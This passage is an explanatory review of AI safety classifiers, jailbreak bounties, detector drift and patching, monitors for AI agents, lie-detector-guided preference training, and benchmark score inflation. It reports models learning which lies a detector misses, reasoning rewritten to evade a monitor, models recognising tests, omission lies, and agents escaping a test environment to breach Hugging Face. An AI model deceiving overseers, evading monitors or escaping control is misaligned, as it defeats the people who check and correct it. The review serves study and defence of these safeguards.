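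The researchers tested each system by paying people to break it, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

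| System | Red-team queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

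### A cheap probe with a stronger classifier behind it

The small first-stage classifier still accounted for about 77% of the two-stage version's compute because it ran on all traffic. The final system replaces it with a linear probe. At each token, the probe takes a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already computed and adds a constant. The result z gives the probability of harm as 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

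Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning. The researchers instead weighted each token's loss in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's score for that token. A token with z = 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3, so the probe can rate the beginning as harmless with almost no increase in loss.

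The same weighting heavily penalizes confident false alarms in harmless conversations, which is useful because a single flag blocks the rest of the reply. The researchers also averaged z over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd token would not trigger a flag.

The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, which made it almost as good as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the fine-tuned classifier's scores than the two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other.

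The researchers chose the mixing weights using the same exchanges they tested on, which may slightly inflate the result, though equal weights did almost as well. The probe alone flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did.

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For escalated exchanges, the final score is

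z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

If the probe gives z = 2 (an 88% probability of harm) and the classifier gives z = −1 (27%), the combined score is z = 0.65 (66%). Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the threshold.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, recording its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

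Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but most of that improvement didn't come from the new design. The old pair of classifiers refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The exchange classifier and the two-stage version both refused less than the final system. The probe clearly reduced compute, to about an eighth of what the two-stage version used.

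### What the failure counts can establish

The exchange classifier had two failures, which are too few to show that it was better than the old pair. If both systems were equally easy to break, chance would split the 15 failures at least this favourably to the exchange classifier about one time in four. For the final system against the old pair, the figure is about 15%. Together, the three systems that judge the whole exchange had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence for judging the whole exchange, but these calculations treat queries as independent, and one skilled person may send thousands of them.

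The researchers also changed the campaign for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, and paying more for attacks that worked on every question. These changes probably made the later systems easier to break, so their lower failure rates are, if anything, stronger evidence that they were more robust. The systems also protected different models, but the researchers think this made little difference.

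In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Four such attacks had succeeded against the old pair, but even at the rate those were found, a campaign of 198,000 queries would find none about a third of the time. The one serious failure took its discoverer 30 hours.

The results for the two-stage version depended on who attacked it. Participants in the bounty program found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Published defences have often failed in this way once attackers adapted to them, some within hours of release.

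An attack can also get past a classifier without giving the attacker much useful help. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack on the old classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that other attacks could preserve even more of the model's ability.

The team found that attacks could get through because of bugs in the software around the classifier, as well as errors in the classifier's judgement, so developers have to test the whole system as users encounter it.

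### How a fixed detector goes out of date

A classifier can miss more jailbreaks over time even if nobody is trying to defeat it. Piet, Chow and colleagues measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

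Retraining the detector each week on its own labels prevented nearly all of this decay. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut misses from about 4% to 0.3% over the whole period. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

A detector can learn from its own labels when new jailbreaks resemble old ones. It still recognizes a slightly changed jailbreak, and training on that example teaches it the new features, which helps it recognize the next change. If an attack is too different, however, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake.

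The detector therefore needs a good start and frequent updates. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed under different schedules.

| Initial labelled data | Retraining | False alarm rate | Fixed detector | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
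| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With only one week of initial labels and a 1% false alarm rate, a detector retrained weekly on its own verdicts missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, while a fixed detector missed 2.0%. The retrained detector also did slightly worse than the fixed one when the researchers saved computation by retraining only on the half of the data it was least sure about. Including the verdicts it is confident about apparently helps keep it from becoming less accurate.

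Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The jailbreaks in their data had changed for other reasons, such as developers training their models to resist older ones. The test was also mild because the researchers generated 3,000 of the jailbreaks from just 76 texts on a public website, sampling the texts according to users' votes and adding different harmful requests. A detector retrained weekly would often have seen the same text before.

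When the researchers tested two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from their data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful replies. For such cases, they had built a second system, active monitoring, which judges a prompt by its effect instead of its wording. If a reply looks harmful, the system tests whether the same prompt also makes a model answer other harmful requests. It caught 51% and 79% of the new attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful replies, with 1% false alarms, and its performance didn't decline over time. But it acts only after the model has replied, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for analysts than to blocking them.

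Research on malware suggests that keeping up with change over time and resisting deliberate evasion are largely separate problems. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors on three years of data. Retraining them on newly labelled samples restored the most accuracy on ordinary files, but attack programs trained to evade the detectors still succeeded 88% to 98% of the time on average. Training the detectors on examples of evasion reduced this almost to zero but did little against ordinary change over time. A method that combined the two did well on both problems, and evasion succeeded 0.6% of the time when the attack program was given full information about the detector.

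### Noticing that a classifier has decayed

Developers may not notice that a classifier is failing, because missed attacks look like harmless requests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that if accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, developers can't detect the drop until correct labels arrive, which can take days or weeks. The paper proposes monitoring the classifier's scores instead, and raising an alarm when their distribution over recent traffic differs enough from the distribution at launch. A second component is meant to restore reliability after an alarm by withholding uncertain verdicts, but it often failed in the paper's tests.

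Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, had more success with repairs. They added a layer that estimates whether each of the classifier's verdicts is correct. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the layer caught as much as 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. They then simulated ten attack campaigns, each in a category of harm new to the layer. The layer's estimates revealed all ten, and in most cases updating the layer fixed the problem without retraining the classifier.

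A classifier can also fail when the model it depends on changes. Some classifiers work from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. According to *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), shifting these numbers by 1% to 2% can make such a classifier's performance collapse while its confidence stays high. The paper recommends retraining the classifier with every model update. Probes probably need retraining too, since they also use a particular model's internal numbers.

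### Patching from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers detect new attacks quickly and patch them, instead of trying to build a classifier that resists every attack. Developers may have seen only one or two examples of a new attack, so Peng and colleagues had a language model write up to 1,000 variations of each example, asking for different kinds of harmful help in the same style. They then fine-tuned a classifier on these variations and harmless prompts.

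The tests of the method covered six jailbreak strategies and three protected models, including GPT-4o. After one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using those strategies fell by 99.6% on average. For variants that the classifier hadn't seen, the rate fell by 93.6%. False alarms rose only slightly.

When the researchers trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks succeeded, counting both seen and unseen variants. When they trained on 1,000 generated variations per strategy, about 1.3% did. Text-matching rules that a language model wrote from the same examples worked well against the strategies it had seen but noticeably worse against new variants.

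The researchers had chosen the unseen variants in advance, so nobody was searching for ways around the patched classifier. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit its weaknesses. They also said that for the method to work in practice, developers have to notice a successful attack before many people use it, and each failure has to do limited harm. A patch the next day comes too late if a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic has since adopted Rapid Response in its production safeguards, but Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison classifier updates that learn from user traffic.

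### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar subjects

Rapid Response does not address how developers find new attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to find them automatically. They first showed how much an unfamiliar disguise can weaken a fixed classifier. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier with 8 billion parameters, blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. It blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests under three different disguises.

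AdaptiveGuard treats a prompt as a possible new attack if it is unlike anything in the training data. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a prompt's internal representation f with the average μ of a group of training prompts:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction and how those variations are related. In one dimension, d is the number of standard deviations between f and μ. The system computes the input's distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one, and flags the input if both distances exceed a threshold. It then updates a small part of the classifier, which is based on GPT-2 and has 137 million parameters.

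The distance test flagged 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. AdaptiveGuard typically needed two update steps to reach its best blocking rate for a new attack, although one attack took 38. After all the updates, its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

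This approach depends on new attacks looking unusual, but some requests are harmful in a new way and worded normally. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on both disguised requests and new kinds of harm. It did fairly well on the disguised requests. On two new categories of misinformation, its distance test never raised an alarm, so it never updated, and its F1 scores were 18.8 and 70.1.

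### A refresh cycle in production

Ming and colleagues describe a system that has updated the safety classifier of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, since April 2026. The company's security staff still find most new jailbreaks, which they collect from customers, internal testing and published research. To find new kinds of harm, the system also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. The staff then decide whether each cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise.

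Once the staff confirm a threat, the system works largely on its own:

1. Language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new category of harm, the harmless ones cover the same subject, so the classifier can't simply learn to block the subject.
2. The deployed classifier judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the classifier got wrong or was unsure about, along with some of the easy ones.
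3. The system retrains the original base model on the examples kept from all rounds so far.
4. It deploys the new version if F1 reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise it trains further or writes new examples, and after a second failure it hands the threat to the staff.

Restarting from the base model and keeping old data also worked best when researchers retrained reward models over several rounds. Here, restarting makes it easy to discard a bad update.

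An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models that wrote the examples handled poorly.

Before the updates, the classifier's errors on a given type of prompt tended to lean in one direction. It caught only 42.6% of harmful requests about gambling, and it flagged 66.9% of the harmless prompts in one unfamiliar style. After the relevant updates, it caught 98.9% of the harmful gambling requests and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless prompts in the unfamiliar style. Keeping some easy examples was important, because training only on difficult ones lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points.

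The final version, which has 1.7 billion parameters, scored between 96 and 99 on six new threats and beat eight open classifiers with up to 8 or 9 billion parameters. The comparison favours the company's classifier because it had trained on examples of these threats and the other eight had not. But it also scored 92 to 97 on three published attacks that its developers had reproduced as separate tests. None of these tests involved attackers who adapted to the updated version. The company still requires human confirmation before each update, partly because this makes the process harder to poison.

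### Current practice at the leading laboratories

In mid-2026, Anthropic had to update a classifier under unusual pressure. Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic announced on June 12 that the US government had restricted foreign nationals' access to the model, and the company suspended access for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Anthropic officials argued the jailbreak was simple, could be achieved with other models and did not reveal a flaw in the safeguards.

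Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. That figure covers only that technique. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a known trick during training, the policy exploited another, and human attackers can also look for alternatives.

The Stack's *US lifts block to let Anthropic's Fable model fly* reports that the model returned on June 30 with a warning that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. The extra flags result from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that could serve either attackers or defenders, and benign uses. A large margin makes the system also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones so that fewer dangerous requests get through.

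Updating a classifier can also make it less strict. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, which had been sending many ordinary health and study questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut such transfers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

The dispute over the Amazon report was partly about what should count as a failure. After the model's return, Anthropic proposed a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. How much a jailbreak adds depends on what other tools can already do. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December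 2021, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects that flaw. The gold label for a safety classifier can therefore change even when the prompt and the reply stay the same.

In addition to using classifiers, Anthropic restricts who can use certain abilities, trains the model to refuse, and checks conversations afterwards. It also invites security researchers to report jailbreaks, which gives it new examples to use when it next updates the classifiers.

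Safeguards differ greatly between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026), FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost is a more practical measure than failures per query, because an attacker with a better method needs fewer queries. But the measured cost still depends on the testers' skill, and a more expert team might have broken the other two models.

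## Monitors that watch AI agents for misconduct

A monitor looks for misconduct by an AI model itself, whereas safety classifiers mostly guard against people who misuse a model. The monitored model is usually working as an agent that runs commands, edits files and browses the web. The monitor is a classifier or a language model that reads a record of this work and flags signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around a restriction.

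People can't check all of the work that AI agents do. According to the FAR.AI talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, closely examining a single coding agent's transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that AI developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

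### What a monitor reads

The simplest monitors read an agent's actions, such as its commands and messages. Actions cause the harm, but their purpose is often unclear. An agent that deletes a log might be tidying up or hiding evidence. Many models also write out their reasoning. If a model includes its plan there, a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect the plan before the agent carries it out.

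Other monitors read the model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true.

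Developers can combine these sources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, continues with a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ends with a human response.

### Alarms and rewards

If a monitor only alerts people, its verdicts don't affect the agent's reward, so training doesn't favour the kinds of misconduct it misses. When a flag does lower the reward, the monitor becomes another judge in training, and the agent can get the same reward by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor can't detect. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and the model's reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) describe in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

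Developers who train an agent against a monitor can therefore lose their warning system. Before such training, a low rate of flags is some evidence that the agent is behaving well, but afterwards it may only mean that the agent has learned what the monitor misses.

### Selection by discarding flagged models

Keeping a monitor's output out of the reward doesn't fully protect the monitor, because developers still act on its flags. They may discard a flagged model or retrain it until the flags stop. Either way, they select for models that the monitor doesn't flag.

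Suppose that 24 of every 100 candidate models would misbehave, and a monitor flags 20 of these and none of the others. If the developers discard the flagged models, 80 remain, and 4 of them would misbehave. The monitor has been very useful, because it has reduced the share of models that would misbehave from 24% to 5%. But running it again would not reduce the share further, because it misses all four.

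Suppose the developers instead retrain the 20 flagged models until they pass. If retraining fixes 15 but teaches the other 5 to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, 9 of the 100 models would still misbehave. That is better than 24, but nearly twice the share that discarding leaves. Retraining is riskier than discarding because it can add new undetected failures to those the monitor already missed.

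This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from reinforcement learning, but it may still matter if the same monitor guides many rounds of repairs. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* comments on OpenAI's decision to withdraw an unreleased model from internal use for further testing. It praises the withdrawal but warns that developers who keep patching the latest problem are "sitting on a time bomb".

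A clean test result can also mislead developers if the model recognizes the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Choosing models by the original score could have favoured those that are good at recognizing tests, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens.

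### Lie detectors as a guide for labellers

Developers can also use a detector to choose which training examples experts review, a middle option between using it only as an alarm and using it directly as a reward. Cundy and Gleave studied this method under the name SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors). A lie detector checks every reply and sends suspicious ones to expensive labellers, who prefer the truth, because the cheap labellers tend to prefer a convincing lie.

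The experiments used DolusChat, a purpose-built set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened.

The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model, usually trained on 5% of the examples. The researchers simulated the labellers by giving each type of reply a fixed reward:

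- 2 for a lie that the detector misses
- 1 for a truthful reply
- −1 for a lie that the detector catches

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a missed lie a 73% chance of being chosen over the truth, and a caught lie about a 12% chance. The reward model was trained on these simulated choices, so the detector's mistakes affected it even though the detector took no further part in training.

Suppose a policy earns 1 for telling the truth, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected one. If the detector catches a share s of lies, a policy that lies without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − s) − s, or 2 − 3s, on average. This exceeds the reward for honesty only when s is below one-third. When s is 70%, the policy would average −0.1. But a policy that learns which lies go undetected can still earn 2 by telling only those, however few there are.

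### When the policy became honest

Cundy and Gleave mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with either GRPO or DPO. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's replies to new prompts were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time. The table shows three of the trained policies, tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Replies that were lies |
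|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the rate of lying jumped above 85% once the detector's sensitivity fell below roughly 70% to 75%. The policies almost always evaded the detector used in their training. Lying at random would not increase reward at these sensitivities, so the policies must have learned which lies the detector misses.

With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities. GRPO trains the policy on replies it generates itself, so it can keep trying new ones until it finds lies the detector misses, while DPO trains only on fixed pairs of replies. This makes DPO safer here, although it usually produces less capable models.

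A strong KL penalty also favoured honesty, because the starting model was fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, weakening the penalty to less than half its usual strength led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, while strengthening it pushed lying toward zero. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 91%. At the weakest penalty, the model came to open every lie with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

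Training a reward model directly on the true reward values generally made the policy lie more, because the model more accurately captured the labellers' preference for undetected lies.

However, the evasion was incomplete. Many lies from the policy trained with the 57% detector scored just below the flagging threshold but well above typical truthful replies. Lowering the threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

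### Larger models and unfamiliar data

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) then tested whether the method works with larger models. They trained Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion, using a variant of GRPO. They held the KL divergence near 0.15 so that each policy could move roughly the same distance.

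Their main measure is the undetected deception rate, the share of all replies that are deceptive and that the detector doesn't flag. To compare policies fairly, they measured it at a threshold of 99.9%, regardless of the threshold used in training. For Llama models trained with a detector that caught 99% of lies, the rate fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. The downward trend was reliable when detectors caught at least 80% of lies, but they ran few experiments with the largest model.

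The larger policies lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the KL limit kept them close to that starting point, so the improvement doesn't mean that larger models are worse at exploiting a detector. With less sensitive detectors, larger reward models showed a stronger preference for undetected lies, which should encourage deception. In most comparisons, the starting policy's honesty and the reward model's preferences had similar effects on the final rate.

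One lie that the detector missed was an omission. An activist asked how plans for a protest were going, and the model knew that the company targeted by the protest had obtained her personal data. Its reply discussed police patrols and counter-protesters but left out the leak. The detector scored this reply 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 it gave a truthful reply that mentioned the leak.

The detector's training data also had to resemble the data used to train the policy. At 90% sensitivity, detectors trained on DolusChat falsely flagged 0.3% of honest replies for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on two other datasets falsely flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. In another test, at high sensitivity, a detector trained on text from other models falsely flagged more than half of the honest replies from an 8-billion-parameter policy.

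These mismatches mainly raised the cost of supervision. Detectors trained on the other datasets still gave undetected deception rates close to those of the matching detector, especially at high sensitivity, but they sent many more honest replies to expensive labellers. Developers can avoid this expense by rejecting every flagged reply. In the researchers' tests, this worked about as well as expert review, and both methods gave undetected deception rates of roughly 10% to 20% once sensitivity reached 90%. Rejecting flagged replies still worked even when false alarms approached 50%. But DolusChat doesn't measure whether replies are useful, so the tests would miss any harm from rejecting so many honest ones.

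Both studies used conversations that contained the facts needed to spot a lie. A language model reading the text could have caught these lies more easily than a probe. Every comparison paired a lie with the truth, which real preference data rarely does. Neither study covered long written reasoning or agents working on long tasks, so the sensitivities that produced honest chatbots may not be enough for agents.

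### How much laboratories rely on monitors

AI laboratories report that monitors are becoming more important but harder to build. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic needs tools that read models' internal activity to catch misconduct during training and deployment. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

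In the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the main way to avoid harm from misalignment in large external deployments and says there is "no substitute" for it. OpenAI describes monitoring mainly as a way to see misbehaviour.

Monitoring can still make a large difference inside a laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as later saying that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. OpenAI made that claim in hindsight, and a known incident is easier to detect than an unfamiliar one.

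Anthropic now publishes measurements of how well it oversees its agents (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that researchers don't understand well how effective many monitoring techniques are or what their limits are, and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

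### Whether accurate monitors belong in training

The case for keeping monitors out of training is strongest when developers don't know what the monitors miss. They can measure a detector's sensitivity only on lies they already have, and training may produce others. After training with a detector that caught 99% of known lies, the 405-billion-parameter model still showed 14% undetected deception at the stricter threshold used for the final measurement. A monitor kept out of training can still serve as a separate check on the trained model.

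But even without a detector, preference training rewards deception if labellers prefer convincing lies. In the simulated labelling, a lie would beat the truth 73% of the time without a detector. A sufficiently sensitive detector reverses that preference for most lies, and the GRPO policy trained with the 95% detector was mostly honest.

However, the safer conditions may be hard to keep in frontier training. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector sensitivity above 90%, a strong KL penalty toward an honest model, and methods that explore less than GRPO. Developers of reasoning models often want more exploration, and some have dropped the KL penalty. These choices make it easier for the policy to find lies that the detector misses.

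The evidence therefore supports using accurate detectors to direct expert labelling, but only with a separate monitor that is never used in training. Cundy and Gleave also recommend such a monitor. It needs to make different mistakes from the training detector, or it will miss the same lies. If it flags the finished model, developers should look for the cause in the training process, because retraining until the flags stop would train the model against this monitor too.

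## Benchmarks scored by a language model

Developers also use static judges to compare finished models. People's votes are the usual standard for judging answers to open-ended requests, but collecting enough votes for a new model can take weeks or months, as Zheng, Pang and colleagues note in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024). A language model can grade the same answers in hours.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the fixed baseline. For each of 805 fixed prompts, it estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than its own. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so a model as good as the baseline scores 50%. Arena-Hard-Auto works similarly with 500 prompts. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, and its judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

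The learner here is the developer, and choosing the best-scoring version can inflate the score in two ways:

reported score − true quality = luck + bias

Luck is the difference between the score on these particular prompts and the same judge's average score over all prompts of that kind. Bias is the difference between that average and a better judge's verdict. Adding more prompts reduces luck but doesn't change bias.

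### What choosing the best version adds

Suppose a model wins half its comparisons on 805 prompts. If each verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√805, or about 1.8 points. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the best result. The highest of 27 independent normal draws is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the published score would be about 3.5 points too high. On 805 new prompts, the chosen version would still be expected to win 50% of its comparisons.

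The expected excess in the best version's score grows slowly with the number of versions tried, from about 2.7 points for 10 versions to 4.4 for 100. Versions of one model also tend to win and lose on the same prompts, which reduces the excess. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best score among 27 versions would be about 2.5 points too high instead of 3.5.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. Scores on a sample are noisier because it has fewer tasks (about 412 for a benchmark of 805), so they scaled the excess down to match the noise of the full benchmark. The table shows four of the benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use a language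 model as judge.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Leader's score | Corrected score | Models in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

Results on the tasks can't establish the order of the models in the leading group. AlpacaEval's correction is only about half a point, partly because few of its 208 models score close to the leader. But the method uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it can't correct for versions that a developer tested and dropped before submitting.

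To check the corrections, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. On average, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Small corrections matter when the top models have similar scores. The record on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of these gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

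Choosing among prompts for a single model inflates scores in the same way. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a method for use after the search for a good prompt has ended. It takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a fresh set of test questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to compute the scores. In tests with 11 open-weight models on a multiple-choice exam, this sometimes changed whether a tuned prompt appeared to beat the default.

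However, the weights in their main experiments were nearly equal. A prompt that scored 10 percentage points higher than another got about 11% more weight. The result is therefore close to the average score of the shortlisted prompts, which may differ from the score of the one prompt a developer would deploy.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among model versions comes from Chatbot Arena, where people, not a language model, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions and published only the best result. The paper reports 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for vision models, and 10 from Google.

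To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies were rated 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied correctly that the ratings' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher rating benefits from this noise. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a developer who finds a better version has done nothing wrong.

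Singh and colleagues and Arena disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated versions of varying skill, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread among versions arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual rating scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes, and a 100-point lead 64%.

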